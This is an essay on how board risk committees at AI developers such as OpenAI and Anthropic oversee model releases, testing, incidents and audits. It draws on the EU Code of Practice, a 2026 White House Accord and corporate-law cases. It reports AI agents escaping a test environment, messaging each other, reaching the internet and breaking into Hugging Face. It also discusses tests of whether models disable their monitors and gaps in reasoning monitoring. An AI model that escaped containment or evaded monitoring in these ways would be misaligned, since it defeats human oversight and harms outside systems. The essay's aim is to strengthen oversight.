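OpenAI's committee has gained power in stages. In May 2024 it could only make recommendations to the full board, with the first due in 90 days. That September, OpenAI said the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Under the October 2025 terms, the committee can require safeguards and can halt a release that the company's own risk thresholds would allow. In *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, an article based on TechCrunch's reporting, Сизов (2026) writes that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model.

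An advisory committee leaves decisions with the executives. They may speak more openly to people who cannot block them, but they can also ignore the committee's advice. A power to delay works well when information is missing. Larkfield's committee, for example, could insist on 200 more runs of the power-grid test. If the executives and the committee accept the results but disagree about how much risk is tolerable, more tests will not settle the dispute, and the committee needs a veto.

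A veto also has drawbacks. Directors who have allowed ten releases may become reluctant to admit that the sixth was a mistake. They may also hesitate to block a release over a moderate worry, so they need lesser powers as well, such as ordering another test.

If the committee has a veto, a launch goes ahead unless the directors object, which is little help if nobody has told them about a bad result. If the company needs the committee's approval, the launch waits and someone has to bring the directors the evidence, though they could still approve it based on a slide showing that every check passed. Requiring approval also brings directors closer to management, so it makes most sense for the few most dangerous releases. Neither power over releases would necessarily stop a company from using a dangerous model internally.

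A board can usually take back the powers it gives an ordinary committee. OpenAI's committee is more secure because it belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. The Foundation alone can appoint and remove the directors of the business, as JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* explains, so it could replace them if they defied the committee.

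In 2025, however, nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business, so replacing that board would have meant replacing themselves. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, secured a partial remedy. Under the terms in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, must be off the business's board within a year of the restructuring. Christiano counts as one of them because he is only a non-voting observer on the business's board. Two directors can raise concerns but cannot outvote the rest of the Foundation's board.

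### Staff, money and advisers

Suppose a committee has four members who each spend 20 hours a month on it. That makes 80 hours, about half of one full-time job, to supervise a company that may publish hundreds of pages of test results with a single model. The members will have to rely on someone to read for them. If that person works for the chief risk officer, the committee's information comes through an executive it is supposed to supervise. Even one analyst who reports to the committee's chair would help.

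Measure 8.2 of the Code gives the committee a basis for requesting resources. The board and top management must oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to everyone with an assigned responsibility for systemic risk, in proportion to the risk. Directors don't usually need computing power, but with it a committee could have someone repeat a doubtful test without taking machines from the research team.

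The Code does not give the committee its own budget or the right to choose its advisers. EU banking law does give a bank's risk committee access to outside experts where necessary. When OpenAI set up its committee, it said the company would retain outside experts to support the work, including the former US officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin. Advisers have less reason to please executives if the committee hires them and can renew their contracts.

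### What the companies have

A signatory must describe in its safety framework how it divides responsibility for systemic risk. The AI Office receives the framework unredacted within five business days of its approval, but the public may see only a summary. The table shows the main arrangements the companies have made public, but omits most staff-only bodies.

| Company | Body | Members | Powers | Reporting line |
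|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Zico Kolter (chair), Paul Christiano and other Foundation directors | Can require safeguards or halt a release | Foundation board |
| Anthropic | Safety and risk committee | Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell | Oversight; whether it can stop a release is unclear | Company board |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees with no financial stake in the company | Elects and removes some directors | Separate from the board |
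| Google DeepMind and Alphabet | Alphabet's audit and risk committees; internal safety councils at Google DeepMind | Directors on the committees; executives and senior staff on the councils | General risk oversight by the committees; review of models by the councils | Alphabet's board for the committees; management for the councils |
| Microsoft | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | Outside directors | Oversight and guidance on responsible AI | Company board |
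| Meta | Audit and Risk Oversight Committee | Outside directors | General risk oversight | Company board |
| Mistral | No AI risk committee made public | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI | No board committee in its 2025 risk framework | Individual "risk owners" among staff | Managing particular risks | Unclear |

OpenAI meets the oversight condition, though probably through a "suitable independent body" rather than a committee of its own board, because the committee belongs to the Foundation and the business has a separate board. The committee's remit clearly covers the business. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes terms that let the committee "oversee and review the safety and security processes and practices of OpenAI".

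Anthropic also appears to meet the condition, because it has a specific board committee for safety and risk. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust would probably not meet the condition by itself. Under the terms Anthropic published in 2023, the trustees would eventually elect a majority of the board, but choosing directors is different from overseeing how the company manages risk. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. The trust matters more as support for the committee, because directors chosen by the trustees have less to fear from investors.

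Microsoft probably meets the condition. Its board committee is expressly charged with overseeing responsible AI, and the company's framework for frontier models refers to board oversight and independent internal audit. But the committee also handles environmental and social policy, so it may not examine the severe risks in the Code closely enough.

Google's position is less clear. Under Google DeepMind's safety framework, important decisions go to internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council, whose members work for the company. These bodies may review models very well, but they look more like management than independent oversight. Alphabet's directors could provide that oversight. In 2025 the company agreed to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance as part of settling a shareholder lawsuit about competition law. The presumption would depend on whether Alphabet has made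 that committee, or another, responsible for its models' systemic risks.

There is too little public evidence to judge Mistral or xAI. Mistral is unlisted and publishes little about its board. With revenue in the hundreds of millions of euros, it has probably outgrown the relief for smaller firms. xAI's 2025 framework assigns people to particular risks, which addresses ownership but not oversight. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, so the relevant committee might now sit on SpaceX's board. Meta cannot use the presumption because it is not a signatory. Its committee of outside directors would look acceptable on paper, but chief executive Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can therefore decide who stays on the board.

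A company with a strong board committee could still fail the other three conditions, which are harder to check from outside. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, the executive responsible for its safety framework. If the chief science officer directs research, holding both roles would conflict with the separation rule, unless another executive did the monitoring. Microsoft may come closest to showing that it meets all four conditions, because it already has internal audit and a responsible AI office separate from its product teams, though it is unclear whether the head of that office belongs to top management.

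### The committee in the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page statement. Each company promises to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls and an independent external auditor or evaluator. The fourth promise is to "designate an independent committee of the board of directors" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The committee oversees the teams operating the controls, receives reports from them and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes any problems they find.

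The Accord is in some ways firmer than the Code. Every signatory, however small, promises a board committee and cannot substitute another body. Signatories also promise external review, which a company needs only "as appropriate" under the Code's presumption. The committee hears directly from the people running the controls, which should make it harder for an executive to soften a bad result before the committee sees it. The committee must also make sure that problems are fixed, which goes beyond ordinary oversight, but the Accord does not say whether it may stop a release to do so.

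The Accord is much thinner in other ways. It does not define "independent", require the monitoring executive to stay out of research and product, or give the committee any resources. Its examples of risks to control are cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems in unintended ways, whereas the Code covers systemic risks more broadly. The Accord also does not specify who the auditors will be or how they should test, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

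The Accord has no legal force of its own either. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that it imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. The Code is also voluntary, but it is backed by the AI Act. An American company that announced a committee and never set it up would mainly risk embarrassment, and perhaps a claim that it had misled investors.

The two texts also cover different companies. Meta rejected the Code but signed the Accord, so it has now promised a board committee for AI. Microsoft signed the Code, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting without signing the Accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have accepted the Accord and at least the Code's safety chapter, and could use one committee for both.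 OpenAI might have to explain which board the Accord refers to, since its existing committee belongs to the Foundation.

On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to "aim to have" an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. A company that has no committee yet could let its executives choose the auditor before the committee first meets. US rules on financial auditing guard against this by having a listed company's audit committee, rather than its management, appoint the outside auditor.

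## What the committee oversees

Several of the Code's commitments require signatories to write documents at each stage of a model's life, from the safety framework to incident reports. The Code does not set an agenda for a board risk committee, but the committee can plan its year around these documents.

The text by Samwald and colleagues does not require the directors to approve the framework or the Model Report. Either document counts as "confirmed" once it has the approvals required by the company's own procedures. If those procedures require only the chief executive's signature, the directors may not see a framework until after it has taken effect. The committee should therefore first have the procedures require its own approval, at least for the framework and the most dangerous releases.

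### Setting the limits

Under Commitment 1, the company writes a safety framework, and Commitment 4 governs the limits in it. For risks such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, the company must define measurable tiers of danger, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The framework also describes the safeguards each tier needs and estimates when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

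Researchers can work out how to measure a tier, but directors should decide how much danger the company may impose on other people. They should ask what could happen to outsiders if a model stayed just below the limit. They should also compare when a model is expected to reach the next tier with how long the remaining safeguards will take to build. If executives expect a model to reach that tier in June and the safeguards will take nine months, the committee can see in January that they won't be ready in time and insist on a later date for the model.

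Companies also change their limits. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023, as its models approached or reached the highest levels in it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). There are good reasons to revise limits, because people who set them for models that did not yet exist will have made some mistakes. But a company also gains most from a looser rule when its models are near or at the limit. The Code requires a changelog of how and why a framework has changed. The committee should approve any change to a limit, and should first ask whether the model now in training would pass under the old wording.

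### Following training and tests

Under Commitment 1, the company also chooses trigger points, such as an amount of training computation, at which testers run quick checks on an unfinished model. Commitment 3 covers the fuller analysis, in which staff test the model thoroughly, gather other evidence such as past incidents, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The company must complete a full assessment at least once before release.

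Directors cannot follow every check. A short report at each trigger point would be enough if it compared the results with the limits, listed the tests that staff had skipped or postponed, and described anything unexpected.

Under Commitment 4, a company may develop, use or release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The committee may therefore face a decision months before launch, when executives want to train a model further or give it to all their staff. Most of these decisions can stay with the executives. The committee should step in when the results suggest that a model will soon pass a limit, since the Code requires the company to act before that happens.

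### Reading the Model Report

Commitment 7 requires the Model Report to contain a detailed justification for accepting the risks, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and all the test results needed to understand the risks. It also includes any available reports from outside evaluators.

The directors should look closely at the conditions for failure and ask who is watching for them. They should also read some of the raw test inputs and outputs to judge whether the summary is fair. The report has to include at least five random samples from each relevant test, and random selection stops anyone from picking the most flattering examples.

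A company may send the full report to the AI Office up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version and the office believes the company is acting in good faith. The committee should not give executives the same extension, because it needs the full report before it decides.

The committee decides whether to approve a release, refuse it or attach conditions, such as limiting access to vetted users. The Model Report must describe how the company decided to go ahead. The company must also keep track of key decisions in case the AI Office asks about them, and it would have little to provide if the committee had approved the release after only a few minutes of discussion.

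### Forty clean runs

Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, has a new model that can work alone for hours. Testers want to know whether it will disable the software that monitors it. Larkfield's framework allows release only if this happens in under 2.5% of runs. The testers report no cases in 40 runs, and the executives ask for approval because 0% is below the 2.5% limit.

As in the power-grid test, the zero rate in those 40 runs could be luck. A model with a true rate of 5%, twice the limit, would have about a 13% chance of 40 clean runs (0.95^40 ≈ 0.13).

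To find the highest plausible rate, the testers can look for the rate p at which 40 clean runs would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^40 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) ≈ 7.2%

The one-sided 95% upper bound is 7.2%, so the test is good evidence against rates above that, but a rate of 4% or 6% is still quite possible. Larkfield has not shown whether the model meets the limit.

With n clean runs, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which first falls below 2.5% at 119 runs. Larkfield has about a third of the clean runs it would need.

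The committee should postpone the release and order 80 more runs. If each run takes six hours and Larkfield can do ten at once, the delay is two days. Before the runs start, the directors should ask whether the first 40 used the version that Larkfield plans to release, because runs on any other version do not count towards the total. They should also ask whether the testers tried hard enough to provoke the behaviour, and make clear that nobody may discard a run after seeing its result.

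The directors also need to decide in advance what to do if the model fails once. One failure in 120 runs gives an upper bound of about 3.9%, so Larkfield would still not have shown that the model meets the limit. It could extend the test to 188 runs, since one failure in that many would bring the bound just under 2.5%. But an unplanned extension after a single failure would raise the chance of passing a model exactly at the limit from about 5% to about 7%. It would be better to find out why the model failed, add a safeguard and start a new test on the changed model.

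Executives could fairly object that this test is too strict. A model with a true rate of 1%, well within the limit, would fail at least once in 120 runs about 70% of the time. The committee can plan a larger test that tolerates a few failures, which takes more computing time but keeps the same limit. For a less serious danger, it could accept 90% confidence, which requires 91 runs without a failure, as long as it chooses that standard before seeing any results.

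If all 80 extra runs are clean, the upper bound is just under 2.5% and the committee can accept that the model meets this limit. But the Code also requires a safety margin for weaknesses in the tests and safeguards, and this result leaves almost none. The committee could reasonably approve the release on condition that Larkfield keeps monitoring the model with a second system that the model cannot reach. The committee should also amend the framework so that "under 2.5%" refers to the upper bound.

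OpenAI published a similar result before it released Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test of whether models would attack the systems around them instead of solving their task, in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra never did. The text of the post does not give the number of tests. Even 20 would show that Astra behaved much better than the older model, but a director would need the number to judge how safe Astra is. Zero attempts in 20 tests gives an upper bound of about 14% on the rate of attempts, while zero in 1,000 gives one of about 0.3%.

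### Watching for incidents

Under Commitment 9, companies must report serious incidents involving their models to the AI Office. After learning of its model's involvement, a company has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must also submit a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

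Directors can rarely meet within two days, so executives should send the first report and tell the committee at the same time. The committee should then decide whether the model stays available and ask whether the incident undermines the case for release. If it does, the company must update the Model Report. Even without an incident, the company must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

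The committee should also see near misses, which the Code defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but did not. A company usually has many more near misses than disasters, and can learn from them before anyone gets hurt.

### Reassessing the framework

Commitment 1 requires a company to assess its framework every 12 months after a release, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate or that staff are not following it. A serious incident or near miss can be such a reason. The assessment must cover whether the framework suits the company's current models and those it expects over the next year. It must also list and explain every case in which the company did not follow the framework.

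The committee should ask who wrote the assessment, because the safety team cannot independently assess a framework it runs. The directors should also be wary of an assessment that lists no breaches, since a company that releases several models a year under complicated rules will probably break one. They then decide whether to accept the assessment, and they set a date for fixing each breach.

### Staff, computing power and pay

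None of this works if the testers lack the staff, money, information and computing power that Measure 8.2 requires the board and top management to oversee. Total budgets are a poor guide to whether testers have enough, because a safety team can grow every year and still not keep up with the models. The committee should ask for a list of the resource requests that executives refused. If Larkfield's testers did 40 runs because they had computing time for only 40, the directors need to know that before they discuss the result.

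A committee should also follow up on temporary increases in safety resources. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI moved staff to security, safety and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), and said it was devoting more computing power to understanding how its models reason. The committee should ask how large the increase is and whether those staff will return to their old jobs once the next launch is close.

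One indicator in Measure 8.3 is that staff who assess risk have the incentives and independence to judge it without bias. A tester whose bonus depends on an on-time launch has a reason to stop testing after 40 clean runs, and so does one whose performance review comes from the head of research. The committee should find out how the company sets testers' pay, who reviews their work and who can move them to another team. Tying pay to the quality of the tests would be better, although someone would have to judge that quality.

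Anonymous staff surveys could also show whether employees understand the framework and feel able to challenge a decision. The directors should see the results for each team, since a company-wide average can hide fear in one group of testers.

### Internal audit

An internal auditor could pick ten of Larkfield's 40 runs, read the logs, and confirm that the testers used the right version of the model and counted every run. Internal audit usually reports to the audit committee, so a company with a separate risk committee should send the AI findings directly to the risk committee as well. Otherwise, the risk committee may not see them until after a launch.

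To support his case for internal audit, Schuett cites studies that associate it with better financial performance, stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These studies are encouraging, but they cover other kinds of company, and good management could explain both the results and the quality of the auditors. No one has yet shown that internal audit makes an AI developer safer.

He concedes that internal audit has three limits. It adds friction, because the staff who answer an auditor's questions are often the ones who should be testing the model. Senior management can capture it, for instance if auditors hope for a job in the business or depend on executives for access. It works only if individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. This last is probably the most serious for AI, because someone trained to check invoices will not notice that a test prompt was too easy.

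The committee can reduce these problems by approving the auditors' plan and budget itself and by adding a few people who have built or tested models. Outside evaluators can supply skills the company lacks, but they and the internal auditors need to agree on who checks what. Otherwise both may examine the published test results while neither looks at a model that only staff use. Schuett thinks that internal audit may not be enough, but that developers should not skip such an obvious first step.

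### The Hugging Face break-in and the pauses

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face offers the best-documented look so far at how a board committee handles a serious AI incident. OpenAI's models, running as agents that act without step-by-step instructions, escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. Meta, like Anthropic, has since said that its models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

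OpenAI's main accounts are a post first published on 21 July and later updated (OpenAI, 2026), a technical report of 26 August, and a summary published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The table combines them with *Path to Astra* and press reports.

| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI | What the accounts reveal about the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | Nothing |
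| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to a cyber test, and on-call staff advised that it could continue | Nothing |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI opened a security incident, made repairs and resumed cyber tests | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in and disclosed it | OpenAI was "regularly briefing" it on new controls |
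| 24–28 July | OpenAI investigated | It had oversight of the review, and OpenAI planned to take the completed review to it |
| 18 August | OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run | No decision |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its findings | OpenAI described it as providing independent board-level oversight |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarted the large run | No decision |
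| 1 September | OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release | No decision |

The early warnings do not seem to have reached the directors. When OpenAI opened the security incident on 5 July, the leaders responsible for the response did not know how significant the agents' messages were, even though another team had seen some of them in May. The committee probably knew no more than those leaders, although someone else could have told it. In its summary, OpenAI accepted that some early signals should have triggered a response sooner.

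The committee's usual briefings might not have alerted it to the model behind most of the break-in, a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. When OpenAI made the committee independent in 2024, it promised that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for "major model releases", as *OpenAI independent safety board stop model releases* quotes. A committee that hears mainly about releases can miss a dangerous model that is never released.

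Monitoring had a similar gap. OpenAI had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, but did not use it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Directors at other developers could ask which tests and training runs are not monitored, and could require executives to report any escape from a test environment within a day, even if it caused no harm.

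The committee was involved after the break-in. The July post refers to regular briefings, and a spokesperson told Fortune on 24 July that the committee had oversight of the review (*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). But OpenAI does not date any briefing in these accounts or describe what the directors asked for or decided. According to the technical report, response teams reported regularly to executive leadership. The report mentions the committee only in general terms, at the end of its action plan.

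It is also unclear who decided on the pauses. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the first time OpenAI had stopped any development over safety concerns. According to Fortune, the company's framework had already committed it to pausing once a model reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI had announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that level for Astra. Executives may therefore have been following a rule that directors had approved, or the committee may have ordered the pause.

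OpenAI also gave different reasons for its actions. On 18 August it told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically. Eight days later it listed delays to training among its responses to the incident. Both could be true, since OpenAI was also worried about Astra. But a committee needs a clear reason for a pause to tell when the problem is fixed. Engineers can test repairs to weak isolation, but better isolation is not enough if the problem is a model that ignores its limits.

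OpenAI restarted the large run after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but did not say who judged them sufficient. It has promised clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. The committee should have to approve restarting any run that the company held back over severe risk, because the executives who want the model also lose money and time while they wait.

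The committee may have examined all of this carefully and approved every step, but outsiders cannot tell. When Christiano joined it in September, he wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and the committee has so far given people little to verify. OpenAI could publish the committee's meeting dates and whether it approved the restart and the release of Astra. Publishing this would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

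## Checking whether the committee works

Meeting dates show that a committee exists, but a committee can meet often and achieve little. The board risk committee of Silicon Valley Bank met 18 times in 2022, up from seven the year before, and the bank collapsed in March 2023. An auditor, regulator or investor who wants to know whether a committee works has to find out what its directors knew and what changed because of them.

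### What a working committee leaves behind

The papers that directors received before a meeting and the list of tasks they assigned after it are usually better evidence of whether the committee works than the minutes. Lawyers often keep minutes brief because shareholders may later use them in court. An entry such as "the committee discussed safety testing" could describe two hours of questions or a two-minute discussion in which nobody asked any.

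An auditor with full access can start from the test logs rather than the committee's papers, which leave out any results the committee never received. At Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, the auditor could pick the ten most worrying results of the past year and check whether each one appears in the committee's papers, how long it took to get there, and whether the original numbers were included. If the directors saw only two of the ten, both after launch, the committee is not working, even if its minutes are good.

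Decisions are harder to interpret. If a committee has approved twenty releases without conditions, it may be approving whatever executives propose, or executives may have learned what it will refuse and fixed the problems before asking. The auditor can compare early drafts of the release proposals with the final ones and ask why they changed. Counting refusals would be a poor test, since a committee could raise the number by refusing trivial requests.

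Requests for resources are easier to trace. The auditor should find out whether the directors knew which requests executives had refused, and what they did about it. A committee that asked for its own analyst, was refused and did not pursue the matter probably has little power over anything else.

Outsiders see much less. The AI Office can demand these documents, but it has to know what to ask for. Investors in a listed American company can usually look up who sits on a committee and how often it met. Researchers have mostly had to rely on companies' published safety frameworks.

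### Scores for published frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI scored 12 companies that had published a framework after promising to do so at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. They used 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework did not mention the subject and up to 100% if it made an exemplary commitment. Wording such as "we may consider" earned lower marks. The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and gave equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. One researcher scored the governance criteria first, and two others then reviewed every score.

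The governance criteria include whether a board committee oversees risk, whether anyone has the job of challenging management, and whether internal audit checks the work.

| Company | Overall | Risk governance | Board committee | Challenge to management | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 10% or less | 50% | 25% |
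| Meta | 21% | 15% | 10% or less | 25% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 50% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 10% or less | 50% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 90% | 10% or less | 0% |
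| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 0% |

The median company scored only 20% on governance, but a company that copied the best provision on each criterion from its rivals would score 75%. Doing the same for risk analysis would score 39%. The researchers suggest that good governance practices already exist but companies have not adopted them, whereas nobody may yet know how to analyse the risks of frontier AI well.

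A further criterion, reporting to senior management and the board, shows why a committee's score means little by itself. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90% for its board committee because its framework gives the board or a risk committee the final decision. But it scored 10% for reporting, so its directors have no clearly described way of getting the information they need to decide. OpenAI and Anthropic both scored 75% for reporting. OpenAI's reports go first to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, but executives can make decisions without the group's advice. Under Anthropic's framework, the chief executive and the official responsible for the framework share their decisions with the board.

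The scores measure what companies have promised in public, and their practice can be better or worse. Microsoft scored 10% or less for board oversight, although one of its board committees is responsible for overseeing responsible AI. xAI released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing it, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. The researchers checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good, so a company could raise its score by adding a few paragraphs. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came second on governance.

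Some scores are already out of date. The assessment of Anthropic covers its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, and Anthropic has since disclosed a board committee for safety and risk. Revisions can also make a company harder to check. Google DeepMind's framework once named three internal councils that would review important decisions, but the next version referred only to an "appropriate governance function", so outsiders checking whether a review took place no longer know which body to ask about.

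The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025 drew on wider evidence, including companies' research and testing. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers a D or D−. SaferAI's researchers put Meta just above Google DeepMind, which suggests how much a ranking depends on whether the graders credit written promises or everything else a company does. Neither assessment can show whether a committee has ever changed a decision.

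### What banks can and cannot teach

Banking offers better evidence on results. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank groups, which held 78% of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. Four of its six parts concerned the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive officer and among the five best paid, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concerned the board's risk committee: whether any independent member had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than the average of about five times a year.

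Their main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year, which averaged 4.7% across the sample. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the financial crisis had about 11% less tail risk in 2007 and 2008, and fewer bad loans. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, a score one standard deviation higher went with 5% to 13% less tail risk, depending on the statistical model. A 13% difference would mean an average fall of about 4.1% instead of 4.7%.

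Cautious banks may both take fewer risks and appoint stronger risk officers. Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting difference in culture. But a bank that becomes more cautious may cut its risks and strengthen the risk officer's role at the same time, and their further tests suggest only that such shifts cannot explain the whole result. Banks with stronger controls also seemed to hold fewer of the mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but this link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed more fully for bank size.

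The study also cannot isolate the committee's effect, because most of the index is about the risk officer. It does suggest that people's standing within a bank matters more than their titles. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, so having one no longer distinguished careful banks from careless ones. In about 69% of the yearly observations, no independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance.

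Silicon Valley Bank would almost certainly have counted as having an active committee, but it had no permanent chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, while rising interest rates were cutting the value of its bonds. When a model showed that the bank had exceeded its limit for interest-rate risk, managers changed the model's assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits, which brought the figure back within the limit without reducing the risk. Larkfield's team lead did much the same when he rewrote the test prompt. The Federal Reserve's review of April 2023 found that the bank's directors received inadequate information from management and failed to hold executives to account. It also blamed the Fed's own supervisors for acting too slowly.

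An AI developer can learn from banks that a risk officer needs rank and a committee needs at least one member who understands the business, but it cannot use the same statistics to check whether its own committee works. Bank share prices move every day and some loans go bad every year, so researchers can compare hundreds of yearly results. There are only about a dozen frontier developers, and the disasters that worry regulators most have not happened. Researchers could count near misses or late reports instead, but a good committee would probably uncover more of both, so a rising count could mean that the committee is working. Tail risk also doesn't measure harm to outsiders, only losses to shareholders.

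### Blue Bell, Boeing and the duty of oversight

Shareholders can sometimes test a board's oversight in court. Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to oversee the company. Directors breach this duty if they make no attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then knowingly fail to monitor it. Lawyers call a lawsuit over such a breach a Caremark claim, after a 1996 case. A shareholder usually brings the claim on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company rather than to people its products have hurt.

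In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a claim to proceed against the directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. Three people had died in 2015 after the bacterium listeria spread through the company's plants. Managers had received ten positive listeria tests during 2014. According to the complaint, none of these results reached the board, and its minutes for that year mentioned sanitation only once, to note that a recent audit had gone well. Blue Bell had no board committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it at board meetings, and no rule requiring managers to pass safety reports to the board.

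The directors replied that government inspectors visited the plants and that the company had safety manuals and commissioned audits. The court answered that this showed managers were following the rules, but not that the board was monitoring safety. A court could say the same of an AI developer's directors if they relied on having a safety framework and outside evaluators but never arranged to see the results.

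The case was at an early stage, so the court took the shareholder's allegations as true, and the parties later settled for $60 million. Most such claims fail, which Strine explains is usually because the board had a relevant committee, regular reports or outside monitors, even if these missed serious wrongdoing. A court dismissed a claim against General Motors' directors over defects that had killed customers, because the company had a system for reporting risk to the board and the shareholders were arguing only that it should have been better. Delaware law therefore gives directors a strong reason to set up a committee but a much weaker one to make it effective, since even a nominal committee that does almost nothing for safety could protect its members in court.

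Directors are more exposed to liability if they ignore clear warnings. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) let shareholders proceed against the directors on both kinds of claim, because they had sufficiently alleged that the board had no system for overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored red flags between the two (The D&O Diary, *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion*, 2021). The judge dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers (Potter Anderson, *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*).

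The directors' public assurances weakened their legal position. JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million* quotes the court as saying that the board "publicly lied about if and how it monitored the 737 MAX's safety". The court was again relying on allegations, and the directors settled without admitting wrongdoing. Their insurers paid the $237.5 million. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety experience and to appoint an ombudsperson employees could take concerns to.

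Boeing set up a board committee for aerospace safety in 2019, after the two 737 MAX crashes. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, and investigators found that the four bolts meant to hold it in place were missing when the aircraft left the factory. The committee had existed for more than four years by then, and the company still had a basic failure in its production line. One accident does not prove the committee useless, and it may have prevented others.

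It is not settled whether the duty covers severe AI risk, and there appears to be no Delaware ruling on the safety of a frontier model. The argument that it does is strongest for a company like Anthropic, which depends on its models as completely as Blue Bell depended on ice cream. It is weaker for a conglomerate, and weaker still where no law requires the safety measure, because Delaware judges are reluctant to punish directors for ordinary business risks. SB 53 and the AI Act help shareholders by turning some safety practices into legal duties. The Delaware cases do not directly govern directors of Microsoft, a Washington State corporation, or of SpaceX, which owns xAI and moved its incorporation to Texas.

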